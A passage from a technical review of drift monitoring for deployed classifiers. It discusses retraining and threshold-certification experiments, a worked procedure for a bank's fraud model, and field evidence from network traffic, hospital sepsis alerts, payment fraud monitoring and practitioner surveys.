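| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Drift-triggered rule | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The rule cost 73% less than yearly retraining and kept about three fifths of the AUC gain from yearly retraining. Its cost of 12 units does not match the reported actions, one retraining and two recalibrations, which add up to 7. The difference of 5 units equals the cost of one training, possibly the initial one.

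The evidence that the rule made performance steadier is weak. With only nine years of data, the 95% interval for the rule's volatility is 0.026 to 0.069, almost the same as for yearly retraining. Low volatility is also a doubtful goal, because a classifier that performed equally badly every year would have zero volatility. A variant with one fewer recalibration had the same AUC and a lower calibration error (0.026 instead of 0.032), but Rahman and Tabassum preferred the version with the higher error because it was less volatile.

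A bank that copied the rule would have a bigger problem, because the rule checks the drift signal before the labels. The earlier attack with small grocery purchases leaves the inputs unchanged, so the signal would stay low and the rule would do nothing, even when the labels show that the classifier is failing. Under severe drift, the rule retrains the classifier even when it has not failed. Averaging across features also weakens the signal. If one numeric feature has a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 0.2 and the other features do not change, the signal is only 0.02, below the lower cut-off of about 0.03.

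Rahman and Tabassum chose the rule's cut-offs using the same years on which they evaluated it. They tried cut-offs between the drift values observed from 2010 to 2018 and chose the pair that gave the lowest volatility within a cost limit. A lender in 2010 could not have done this, because it would not have had the later data. The experiment also assumes that a year's defaults are known at the end of that year, although lenders may wait 12 to 36 months to learn of them.

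### Checking a new model before it takes over

The system that Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) present in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* uses labels to decide whether to retrain. It retrains only if all of these conditions hold:

- A detector has found a change in the classifier's errors.
- At least 70% of the labels in the planned training window have arrived.
- The classifier's accuracy has fallen by a set amount since before the change.

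If the detector finds a change but another condition fails, the system sends an alert and keeps the current model. A retrained model has to pass a trial in which it handles 20% of the cases until 300 labels have arrived, then all of them until another 600 have arrived. The old model stays ready during the trial, and the system rolls back to it if the new one does worse or the inputs look corrupted. After a rollback for corrupted inputs, the system does not retrain until the inputs have been clean for a while or a time limit has passed.

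Sadeghian and colleagues tested this on 13 streams with labels that arrived 800 cases late. Eight were public datasets, such as flight delays and electricity prices, and the other five added artificial drift or corruption to such data. A policy gained one point for each correct prediction and lost a set number of points for each retraining. It lost 5% of that number for each alert and 20% for each rollback.

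When the penalty for a retraining was no more than one wrong prediction, the best policy on every stream was to retrain either on a fixed schedule or after every alarm. The full system beat retraining after every alarm on only three of the 13 streams. It did better when the penalty was high. On four streams, it beat fixed-schedule retraining, retraining after every alarm and never retraining over a range of penalties. Depending on the stream, that range began at 41 to 237 wrong predictions per retraining and ended at about 960 to 1,980. These figures do not transfer directly to the bank, because the experiment counted all errors equally and a missed fraud costs the bank nine times as much as a false flag.

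When the penalty for retraining was low, the trial usually lowered the score. With a penalty equal to one wrong prediction, removing the trial raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams. In a test with subtly corrupted data, the system rolled back at least once after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, but it scored about 25,800 points less than retraining after every alarm, a gap equal to about 5% of the number of cases in the stream. The system's clearest advantage was retraining less often before any injected drift. On one stream with abrupt drift, it retrained twice per run in that period, compared with 17 times for retraining after every alarm.

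A simpler policy did better than the full system on 10 of the 13 streams when one retraining was counted as equal to ten or fewer wrong predictions. After an alarm, this policy multiplies the measured loss of accuracy by the average number of cases between alarms, and retrains if the result is at least the number of wrong predictions assigned to retraining. The bank could make the same comparison in money. The fraudulent grocery purchases in the earlier example add 4,455 units of cost per 100,000 payments. If the bank handles 100,000 payments a day and expects the attack to last ten days, retraining for less than about 44,600 units is worth considering. This is an upper limit, because a new classifier would not catch every such fraud.

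Delayed labels make the trial slow, because the bank has to wait for them before it retrains and again in each of the trial's two stages. If labels take ten days, the whole process takes at least a month, and a two-week attack would be over before the new classifier took full effect.

The experiment also cannot show how useful an alert is, because nobody in the simulation investigates alerts, so they can only add to the costs.

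#### Asking whether the new model is better

Allowing updates only after accuracy has fallen can block useful ones. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a customer's message. They compared two tests for accepting an update. One checks whether the current model has become worse, and the other checks whether the updated model is better on 80 new labelled cases.

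With the smaller of the two models, the test for deterioration blocked adaptation to a new set of customer requests because the model was no worse on them than on its usual data, even though an update could have gained 17 to 26 percentage points. Across all the data, accuracy was 4.6 points lower with this test than with the test for improvement. The test for improvement rejected every update when the data had not changed. But with the larger model, this test also rejected updates that seemed to add 2.5 to 7.5 points, because 80 cases were too few to confirm gains of that size.

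### Certifying a threshold with labels

Operators can keep the same model and change which cases it decides alone. A language model may answer when it is confident and pass other cases to a person. A bank lets payments with low fraud scores through and sends the rest to investigators. The operators want a limit on the error rate among the cases that no person checks.

Learn-then-Test, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2021, chooses a threshold that comes with such a limit. In the version that Saeed and colleagues use, the operators set a target error rate α, say 10%, and a probability δ, also 10%, of choosing a threshold whose error rate exceeds α. They use half of the labelled cases to propose thresholds and test these on the other half, from the strictest to the most permissive. A threshold passes if an upper confidence limit on its error rate is below α. Testing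 stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last threshold that passed.

The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test, which happens with probability at most δ. It therefore needs no Bonferroni correction, however many thresholds it tests, but it needs many labels when the target is strict. With 200 decided cases and a target of 5%, a threshold passes only if at most five decisions were wrong. At that target, Saeed and colleagues could not certify a threshold on normal data in four of six runs, and the procedure stopped too early in a fifth run. The system then sent every case to a person.

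The certificate is valid only if future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and an alarm is evidence that they may not.

#### Switching to a stricter threshold

SHIFT-JEV has two certified thresholds, one from normal data and one from two other datasets that imitate drift. After an alarm, it applies the stricter of the two to every case, so an alarm can never make the system decide more cases alone.

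Saeed and colleagues tested the alarms on streams of 200 normal cases followed by 200 in which some or all came from a changed source. In one test, the changed source contained the same news topics in very different proportions. Monitors of the model's confidence and of each article's distance from the reference articles detected this in at most 1% of streams, because each article still looked normal and the model was as confident as before. A test that counted the predicted topics in windows of 50 cases detected the change in 95% of streams with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 cases. When only half of the cases came from the changed source, it detected the change in 80% and 86% of streams.

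This test relies on the same idea as black-box shift estimation, that a change in class frequencies changes the predictions. A fraud score would probably work better than the confidence signals that failed, because more fraud produces more high scores, whereas confidence does not distinguish clearly fraudulent payments from clearly genuine ones.

Saeed and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of streams without drift would cause a false alarm. In 50 new streams per model, the predicted-topic test raised false alarms in 6% of streams with the smaller model and 10% with the larger one. The 10% is five streams, and a monitor with a true rate of 5% would give false alarms in five or more of 50 streams about one time in ten. Even 5% is too high for continuous use. If that rate applies to every 400 cases, a bank with 100,000 payments a day would get about a dozen false alarms daily.

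To measure the effect of the switch, Saeed and colleagues compared their system with one whose threshold never changes. The table shows how many of 50 streams exceeded the 10% error target after the change, and the share of cases each system decided alone.

| Change | Model | Streams above target, fixed threshold | Streams above target, SHIFT-JEV | Cases decided, fixed threshold | Cases decided, SHIFT-JEV |
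|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder knowledge questions | Smaller | 98% | 44% | 18.2% | 9.2% |
| Harder knowledge questions | Larger | 100% | 84% | 66.5% | 59.3% |
| Very unequal news topics | Larger | 20% | 0% | 93.5% | 86.3% |
| Requests that often fit no option | Smaller | 20% | 38% | 14.0% | 4.6% |

The two systems also use different risk scores and certified thresholds, so the switch may not explain the whole difference. In the last row, most of the decisions that the stricter threshold removed were correct, and the remaining ones were less accurate as a result. A stricter threshold helps only if the score still ranks the errors correctly.

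An alarm may not be necessary. In a separate test without streams, Saeed and colleagues applied the stricter threshold to every case from the start. This exceeded the target in 3 of 27 tests with the smaller model and 2 of 27 with the larger one. Choosing the threshold according to how unusual each case looked exceeded it in 4 and 6 tests, respectively. With the stricter threshold, the larger model decided 52.7% of the changed cases alone instead of 60.1%. Saeed and colleagues found this after the fact and say it needs confirmation.

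#### Certifying again in every window

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) compared nine policies for a model that sorts short requests into five intents. The model had to be right in at least 95% of the cases it decided alone. People labelled every case it passed to them and a random 5% of the cases it decided. Each label cost one unit, and each wrong automatic decision cost ten.

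Every stream had 9,000 cases, and the change began between case 3,000 and case 5,000. In one kind of stream, topics appeared that were missing from the training data. In another, two pairs of intents swapped labels, which is concept drift with unchanged inputs. The table shows the share of 500-case windows after the change in which the model missed the 95% target, averaged over 60 streams of each kind.

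| Policy | New topics: windows below target | New topics: cost per case | Swapped labels: windows below target | Swapped labels: cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adapt | 94% | 0.920 | 96% | 0.883 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 94% | 0.917 | 95% | 0.879 |
| Retrain when audits show a broken target | 86% | 0.764 | 93% | 0.825 |
| Retrain every 3,000 cases | 83% | 0.720 | 62% | 0.806 |
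| Recalibrate in every window | 57% | 0.742 | 38% | 0.781 |
| Re-certify the threshold in every window | 37% | 0.668 | 21% | 0.773 |

Re-certification with Learn-then-Test had the lowest cost and missed the target least often, but it still missed the target in 37% of windows after new topics appeared. Brom and Weigang conclude that drift this large calls for a human decision about the model. They later ran a version of recalibration that forgets old data faster. It missed the target in 26% of windows with new topics and 22% with swapped labels, but when new topics appeared it cost more than re-certification.

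Adaptive conformal inference did almost no better than never adapting. A likely reason is that it controls how often prediction sets miss the true answer, rather than the model's accuracy on the cases it decides alone.

Re-certification used 302 labels per 1,000 cases with new topics and 572 with swapped labels, while the audit-triggered policy used 110 and 133. By the study's labelling rule, the re-certified model passed about 27% of cases to people in the streams with new topics and 55% in those with swapped labels. If the bank needed labels for 30% of its payments, it would have to check roughly 12 times as many as its investigators handle now.

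The audit-triggered policy, the one Brom and Weigang had proposed, reacted slowly because it had only about 25 audited cases per window and required 99% certainty that the model was missing its target. When new topics appeared, it typically first retrained 1,924 cases after the change. It failed its preregistered success criterion. The comparison that favors re-certification was exploratory, and re-certification had ranked last in the tuning runs, which used shorter streams.

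Unnecessary retraining also made results worse. In another set of streams, the language of the requests changed from Portuguese to English, which hardly affected the model's accuracy. The model that never adapted missed the target in 3% of windows, and the one that retrained every 3,000 cases missed it in 26%. Recalibration and re-certification never missed it.

### Ignoring harmless changes in the inputs

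*WATCH* is designed to avoid alarms about harmless changes. Like the conformal test martingales described earlier, it bets on how each new case ranks among stored ones. It ranks cases by how badly the model predicted them, so it needs their labels.

When the inputs change, *WATCH* reweights the stored cases to match the new inputs. Suppose students made 10% of the stored payments and make 20% of the current ones. Each stored student payment counts double, and each other stored payment counts 80/90, or about 0.89. *WATCH* estimates the weights with a second classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. If the weights are right and the labels still depend on the inputs in the same way, the bets cannot make a profit on average, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen limit.

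A second martingale bets only on the inputs. It starts the reweighting when it detects a change, and it also helps to explain alarms:

| Martingale on inputs | Martingale on prediction errors | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Harmless change in the inputs |
| Change | Alarm | Change in the inputs that reweighting cannot handle |
| No change | Alarm | Concept drift |

The researchers tested the harmless case on a medical spending survey, changing the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The model's prediction intervals still covered the true value at least 90% of the time. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, while the weighted one did not and produced narrower intervals. On photographs, the ordinary version raised an alarm when about half the images were slightly brighter. The weighted version raised one only at the strongest brightness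 setting, with 30% of the images unaltered.

For concept drift on three tabular datasets, the weighted martingale needed 116, 190 and 173 cases on average to raise an alarm. A sequential test that tracked the coverage errors directly, with a comparable false-alarm guarantee, needed 537, 603 and 803. The ordinary martingale was as fast as the weighted one, so the weights helped only by preventing unnecessary alarms.

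Early versions of the paper stated the main theorem without a condition it needs, which is that a new case may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The researchers have since corrected the theorem and say the practical results do not change.

*WATCH* adapts prediction intervals and never moves a decision threshold. It adapts to harmless changes, after which the bank should leave its threshold at 0.10 anyway. Label drift changes how likely the same payment is to be fraudulent, and reweighting the inputs does not restore the old relationship. Label drift also changes the inputs, so *WATCH* might report a change in the inputs that it cannot handle, although the bank could correct its threshold with one multiplication. A new type of fraud that changes both the inputs and how they relate to fraud could get the same diagnosis. *WATCH* also needs the label of each case soon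 after the prediction.

### A procedure for the fraud classifier

Suppose a drift monitor on the bank's scores raises an alarm. The following procedure combines these experiments with the calculations in earlier sections.

#### Confirm the alarm

The team first checks for faults in the data feed, such as a missing field or a changed unit, and compares the window with the same season in an earlier year. It then repeats the test on a new window. In the earlier example of a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 3.2% and drift in one window out of 100, about one alarm in five is real. If the new window also raises an alarm, and false alarms in the two windows are independent, the probability of real drift rises to about 86%. False alarms are not independent if the reference window is unrepresentative, so it helps to use a different reference sample for the second test.

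Waiting for the second window can cost less than reacting at once. Suppose the bank lowers its threshold from 0.10 to 0.041, the right value if fraud has risen to 5% and still looks the same. If fraud has stayed at 2%, the change costs the bank about 570 units per 100,000 payments. If fraud has risen to 5%, the change saves about 770. The change lowers the bank's expected cost only if the probability of such a rise exceeds about 43%. One alarm is not enough evidence of that, and two may not be either, because real drift can also be a harmless change in the inputs.

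#### Sample labels

The bank needs labels for both flagged and unflagged payments. Investigators already provide the first kind, and a random audit provides the second. Together they give an estimate of recall. Consider two situations in which fraud has risen to 5%, with an audit of 500 unflagged payments:

| | Fraud looks the same | Fraudsters changed tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged per 100,000 payments | 4,000 | 2,500 |
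| Frauds found in the audit | about 5 | about 13 |
| Estimated frauds missed per 100,000 payments | about 950 | about 2,500 |
| Estimated recall | 81% | 50% |
| Approximate 95% interval for recall | 64–93% | 37–65% |

The intervals overlap only slightly, but the team should extend the audit if the estimated recall is close to 65%. Cardholders can confirm or deny a payment within days, so the audit doesn't have to wait for the usual fraud reports.

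#### Test the ranking

If recall and the false-positive rate match their old values, the label-shift assumption is plausible. If recall has fallen, the team compares the scores of the missed frauds with the scores of those missed before the alarm. If the additional missed frauds score just below 0.10, the ranking is probably intact, and a lower threshold or recalibration would catch many of them. If they score near 0.001, like the fraudulent grocery purchases, no practical threshold would catch them. A fall in AUC is weaker evidence, because AUC can also fall after a harmless change in the mix of payments. With only a dozen missed frauds, the score comparison can distinguish only clear cases.

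#### Correct the threshold and certify it

The bank applies the correction that the earlier table gives for the kind of drift. For example, if only the fraud rate has changed, rising to 5%, it moves the threshold to 0.041. It also keeps a frozen model running with the old threshold for comparison.

The bank then tests the new threshold on payments it did not use when choosing the threshold. Suppose it wants 90% confidence that at most 1% of unflagged payments are fraudulent. An audit of 500 payments passes only if it contains at most one fraud. Normally 0.41% of unflagged payments are fraudulent, so even a good threshold passes only about 39% of the time. With 1,500 payments, the audit may contain up to nine frauds, and a good threshold passes about 90% of the time.

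The 1% limit may be too strict after a real rise in fraud. At 5% fraud and the cost-optimal threshold of 0.041, about 0.8% of unflagged payments are fraudulent, and an audit of 1,500 of them would pass about a quarter of the time. The bank then needs a larger audit or a higher limit. It should not keep lowering the threshold until an audit passes, because that would flag payments that are cheaper to let through.

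#### Escalate

The team hands the decision to the people responsible for the fraud system if the data feed is faulty, labels will not arrive in time, the ranking has deteriorated, or no affordable threshold passes the audit. They can block a type of purchase, retrain the classifier or add investigators. They also set an expiry date for any temporary threshold.

No experiment has tested the whole procedure or used it on fraud data with real label delays. The evidence for the individual steps varies.

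| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Check for corrupted inputs | Tested. The filter of Sadeghian and colleagues caught 99.9% of obvious corruption and 0.5% of subtle corruption |
| Repeat the test on a new window | Reasoned, from detection and false-alarm rates |
| Wait before moving the threshold | Reasoned, from the bank's assumed costs and scores |
| Audit a random sample | Brom and Weigang used 5% audits, but the estimate of recall is reasoned |
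| Look at the scores of missed frauds | Reasoned |
| Correct the threshold for label shift | Tested on simulated data where the label-shift assumption held, but not as a response to an alarm |
| Certify the threshold on new labels | Tested on short text requests, where it still missed the target in up to 37% of windows |
| Escalate to a person | Reasoned. No experiment measured what people achieve after an alert |

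## Evidence from deployed systems, practitioners and monitoring software

Unlike injected drift, natural drift has no known date or size, so researchers can only compare the drift signal with other measurements from the time, such as accuracy, the number of alerts or complaints from staff. One such record for a Wasserstein monitor covers a year of network traffic.

### A year of network traffic

Encryption hides the content of most internet connections, so network operators train classifiers to recognize the service behind a connection from the size, direction and timing of its first packets. In *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025) ran a drift monitor on a public dataset with well over 100 classes and a year of traffic from an internet provider's backbone.

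Each day, the monitor computes a normalized W1 for every feature between that day's traffic and a reference window, which at first is one week long. It then combines the distances into one signal,

S = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the distance for feature i and wᵢ is how much the classifier relies on that feature. The weights add up to 1. A feature with a weight of 0.40 that moves by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the signal, while a feature with a weight of 0.01 that moves just as far adds 0.001. The monitor raises an alarm when the signal reaches 0.05. The software then replaces the oldest samples in the reference window with that day's traffic and retrains the classifier.

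For comparison, Soukup and colleagues also ran a copy that never retrained. They repeated both runs with equal weights for all features.

| Weights | Classifier | Alarms in the year | Mean signal | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By importance | Never retrained | 191 | 0.053 | 0.55 |
| By importance | Retrained after each alarm | 33 | 0.029 | 0.86 |
| Equal | Never retrained | 335 | 0.086 | 0.55 |
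| Equal | Retrained after each alarm | 28 | 0.026 | 0.86 |

Retraining after alarms was far better than never retraining, but 33 retrainings on fixed dates might have done as well. In the experiments described earlier, a fixed schedule was often hard to beat when retraining took few resources. The correct label for each day's traffic was also available immediately, unlike labels for fraud.

Each retraining also updated the reference window, so the monitor compared new traffic with more recent traffic. The fall from 191 alarms to 33 therefore does not mean the traffic became more stable.

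The weights made almost no difference when the classifier was retrained. Without retraining, they cut the alarms from 335 to 191, but they also lowered the average signal while the cut-off stayed at 0.05, which alone could explain much of the reduction. The equal-weight monitor raised alarms on all but about 23 days of the year, so it must have done so on more than half of the days before March, when the classifier first failed badly.

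#### When the signal and accuracy parted

| Period | Drift signal | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Peaked | Dropped sharply |
| Weekends | Rose, sometimes almost to the cut-off | Hardly changed |
| Between alarms, for example from May to July | Hardly changed | Fell |

Soukup and colleagues attribute the March change to the equipment that recorded the traffic, so user behavior may not have changed. Retraining was sensible because the new measurements persisted. If the cause had been a temporary fault, retraining would have fitted the classifier to faulty data.

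They suggest that a different alarm threshold would trigger retraining more often and keep F1 higher between alarms. A lower threshold would do that, but it would probably also cause an alarm every weekend, because the weekend signal already came close to the current threshold. No single threshold on this signal separates the harmless weekends from the harmful decline between May and July.

Soukup and colleagues then removed the 28 classes that had drifted most often. Mean F1 for the remaining classes was 0.91, but the classifier retrained 53 times instead of 33. The gain could come from the easier classes, the extra retraining or both.

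#### A "5%" that is not a false-alarm rate

Soukup and colleagues give the alarm threshold as "α = 5%" for both of their statistics. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which they apply to single classes with fewer than 1,000 samples a day, α is a significance level, so a single test on unchanged, independent data raises a false alarm about 5% of the time. For W1, α is a cut-off of 0.05 on the distance itself, so the false-alarm rate depends on the window size.

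If normalization means dividing by the standard deviation, this cut-off is below the noise floor for bell-shaped features when each window holds 1,000 cases and well above it when each holds 10,000. Nobody knows which days in this dataset were free of drift, so the true false-alarm rate can't be measured.

### Sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Many US hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic, an electronic health record company. The model scores each patient repeatedly and alerts staff when the score passes a decision threshold. The University of Michigan paused these alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported getting too many.

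Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems. They used a threshold of 6 and included at most one alert per patient per day. The table shows daily figures for selected weeks, numbered from each health system's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
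|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled in the three weeks after the first case, for at least two reasons. Hospitals canceled planned operations, which removed many patients who were unlikely to trigger an alert. If that had been the only change, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share to about 14%. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from additional alerts, perhaps because the remaining patients were sicker.

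The two measures also moved at different times. One week after the first case, the flag rate had already left its earlier range, but the number of alerts was still normal. A monitor of the flag rate would have reacted first, but to a change in the mix of patients that gave nurses no extra work. Their workload did not clearly rise until the third week.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their data cannot show whether the extra alerts were false. They also note that hospitals had built their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have been of little use for a COVID-19 patient. A controller that held the share at 9% would have sent about 620 alerts a day in the third week, fewer than before the pandemic, whether or not more patients needed help. Michigan's pause stopped the alerts entirely, but people made that decision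 and could review it.

#### Accuracy of the same model elsewhere

Later studies measured the accuracy that Wong and colleagues could not. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, with the same version of the model and the same threshold of 6. The model raised an alert in 4.9% of visits. About 31% of the patients with an alert had sepsis at some point in the visit. When only sepsis within a six-hour window counted, just 7.6% of alerts were correct and the model detected 14.7% of cases. The median lead time before sepsis was zero minutes.

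The gap between 31% and 7.6% comes entirely from the definition of a correct alert. A team that tracks precision over time therefore has to keep that definition fixed, or a change in the definition will look like a change in the model.

The first version of the model used the same coefficients at every hospital. Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital system trains this version on its own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, so the model ranked patients well, but precision was low and the alert burden was high. The researchers recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. These figures don't show how accuracy changed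 when alert volumes rose in 2020.

#### Slower decline in other medical models

Guan and colleagues review studies that did follow accuracy over several years. In one, four models that predicted hospital deaths from 1.83 million patient records in Maryland remained useful for more than a year after training, then declined gradually. In another, five models of cardiac surgery risk became less accurate on United Kingdom data between 2012 and 2019, and the researchers linked the decline to changes in both the patient data and the importance of individual variables. In the kidney-injury study described earlier, only calibration deteriorated, so a team that tracked only AUC would have missed the decline.

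The model itself can also change. Guan and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology examination questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. W1 on the inputs was zero because the questions were identical. A hospital or bank that rents a model from a supplier can detect such changes by regularly sending it a fixed set of cases, although some language models also vary their answers by chance.

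### Payment fraud before the labels arrive

The loan-policy experiment described earlier replayed old data with cut-offs that the researchers chose in hindsight. SAMM, a monitor from Feedzai, which sells fraud detection to banks and merchants, had to set its threshold as the data arrived (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019, *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*).

SAMM uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the distribution of the classifier's scores in a current window, about half a day of transactions, with the distribution over the previous three days. Pinto and colleagues also tried the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and two similar ones, which gave much the same signal but were noisier in some cases. They did not test W1. Because the monitor needs only the scores, it can raise an alarm weeks before anyone reports the fraud.

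The same alarm can require opposite corrections. The bank should be less strict if a popular product goes on sale and genuine customers suddenly make unusual payments, but stricter if thieves attack. SAMM therefore sends a report with each alarm. A second model learns to tell the current transactions from the earlier ones, and the report lists the 100 transactions that stand out most. To check the explanation, SAMM removes these transactions step by step and recomputes the signal. If the signal falls much faster than when SAMM removes transactions at random, the listed transactions probably caused the alarm.

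The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of all earlier values of the signal. On a stable stream, the signal is therefore above the threshold for about 5% of transactions, however small the fluctuations are. The percentile limits how often the monitor is in alarm but does not distinguish drift from noise. The reference window also moves with the data, so the monitor can miss a slow change, as described earlier.

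#### What the data scientists thought

Pinto and colleagues tested SAMM on more than 22 million real payments over seven to eight months. Three datasets came from a transport company and two from an online shop. They had no confirmed list of past changes to check the alarms against, so they asked data scientists who worked with these datasets every day to rate 100 reports, 52 that followed alarms and 48 from quiet periods when the signal was near zero. The scores ran from 1 to 5 for confidence that the alarm was real.

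Reports after alarms received higher scores overall (p = 0.037). The difference was also significant for the transport company, but not for the online shop (p = 0.37). Once the raters saw the removal test, alarms scored higher in both groups, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the removal test uses the same signal that selected the alarms.

A lower alarm threshold and a new version of the fraud model probably explain the poor result for the online shop. Pinto and colleagues had lowered the threshold to the 85th percentile because they expected more unusual events there, and they suspect that this added false alarms in the months before the model changed. The largest peak in one of the shop's datasets came when the company deployed the new version, which changed the scores at once, so the old scores were no longer a useful baseline.

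Comparing the clearest alarms with the quietest periods is also an easy test. The ratings do not show how many alarms were fraud attacks or whether the classifier had become less accurate. Feedzai planned to include SAMM in its fraud product, but the ratings cannot show whether SAMM later reduced customers' losses.

### What practitioners report

To see how common Wasserstein monitoring is, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, offer a partial answer. They carried out a multivocal literature review, which covers websites, technical documentation and company blogs as well as academic papers. Their search returned 9,147 results, which they filtered and supplemented with references until they had 136 sources, 100 academic and 36 from outside formal publishing. They list the statistics that each source uses for feature drift:

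| Statistic | Sources |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 19 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 12 |
| Wasserstein distance | 9 |
| Population stability index | 9 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 7 |

The Wasserstein count includes 3 sources that call it the earth mover's distance. These counts measure how often sources mention a statistic, not how many companies use it. Naveed and colleagues excluded papers that only present a new drift-detection method, which probably lowers the Wasserstein count.

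#### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many useless alarms stop responding to them, which engineers and nurses both call alert fatigue. The 2025 review attributes alert fatigue to alarm thresholds that teams set by hand and to monitors that ignore the context in which the model works. Only one of its 136 sources listed preventing alert fatigue as a goal.

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Respondents complained of alert fatigue and difficulty setting alarm thresholds. The sample is not representative, since the researchers recruited mostly through direct messages on LinkedIn and a paid survey panel, and more than a third of the respondents lived in Pakistan. The survey paper also summarizes earlier interview studies with similar findings. Shergadwala and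 colleagues spoke to 13 practitioners, who described drift detection as unreliable and wanted alerts that did not overwhelm them. Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers, who found it hard to investigate alerts and to keep track of data quality.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) cites work by Leest and colleagues in which some teams ignored their drift monitors or switched them off after repeated alarms that required no action. If only one alarm in five is real, as in the earlier calculation from the Trendyol detection rates, a team learns that most alarms do not matter. Even if its monitor detects 80% of real drift, the team could end up acting on almost none of it.

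### What monitoring software offers

The 2025 review also records which drift statistics appear in its sources for individual products:

| Product | Statistics for feature drift |
|---|---|
| Vertex AI (Google's cloud platform) | Jensen-Shannon, largest difference in any one category or bin |
| SageMaker Model Monitor (Amazon's cloud platform) | Kolmogorov-Smirnov, t-test |
| Arthur AI | Wasserstein, Jensen-Shannon, Kullback-Leibler, population stability index |
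| NannyML | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
| MLRun | Kullback-Leibler, Hellinger, total variation |

The same data can therefore cause an alarm in one product and none in another. The review does not compare the products' default cut-offs or window sizes, which matter as much as the choice of statistic. As described earlier, DataEval uses a ratio of distances by default and alibi-detect uses a Bonferroni-corrected test, so a team that moves from one library to the other cannot reuse its alarm threshold.

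The popular open-source library Evidently uses both the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the Wasserstein distance. According to Soukup and colleagues, Evidently's own comparison favors the Wasserstein distance for datasets with more than 1,000 cases and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for smaller ones. Soukup and colleagues found support for this in their own experiments, where the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flagged more features on large samples. Following this advice reduces alarms about tiny changes, but a team still has to choose a cut-off that suits its window size.

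#### Automatic alarms, manual investigation

A second review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), covers 94 sources on systems in real use, including language models. Most of the products and methods it covers detect problems and send alerts automatically. People still choose what to monitor and do most of the work of finding the cause. Some systems retrain automatically after an alarm, while others wait for a person to approve retraining.

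Automatic retraining can therefore happen before anyone has found the cause. The network-traffic software retrained several times in a row in March, although the recording equipment was the cause. At a bank, the same design would retrain the fraud classifier after a data feed broke, unless someone had added a check.

Monitoring also focuses on what is easy to observe. In the 94 sources, feature drift was among the most commonly monitored properties, while only two described monitoring concept drift, which requires labels to detect.

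There is little evidence that these monitors help. Of the 78 sources that present a method or a tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and nine report one in live production. Many of the 45 are product websites. One company reports that it has monitored more than 10 billion predictions, which shows that its software can handle the volume but not that its alarms were correct. Few sources measured whether monitoring changed what staff did or how much money the business lost.

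### Unknown dates, unknown causes and unreported failures

The date of the first COVID-19 case in the hospital data is known, but the share of patients with an alert, the number of alerts and perhaps the model's accuracy changed on different days, so there is no single date from which to measure detection delay. In the network data, the researchers inferred the cause of the March drift afterwards and could not trace the later decline between alarms to a specific event. In the fraud data, the researchers knew when a new model went live but had no confirmed list of changes in the payments. Researchers therefore cannot calculate false-alarm or detection rates from these three datasets as they can from the controlled experiments.

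Finding the cause also requires information from outside the stream. The sepsis scores could have risen because patients were sicker, because the hospitals had sent healthier patients home, or because COVID-19 produced the same vital signs as bacterial sepsis. Each cause calls for a different response, but the alert counts are compatible with all three. Doctors' later diagnoses could help distinguish the causes if the hospitals had linked those diagnoses to the alerts.

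Published cases are also a biased sample of failures. Nurses complained because the sepsis model produced too many alerts. If it had stopped alerting for one group of patients, nurses would have had no extra work to complain about. A masked failure is even harder to find because the dashboard looks normal.

In the survey of 91 practitioners, 30% said they had never encountered a problem with a model in production. Some may have had reliable models, and others may have had no way to notice a failure. The second explanation is plausible because an earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues found that most models in production had no monitoring.
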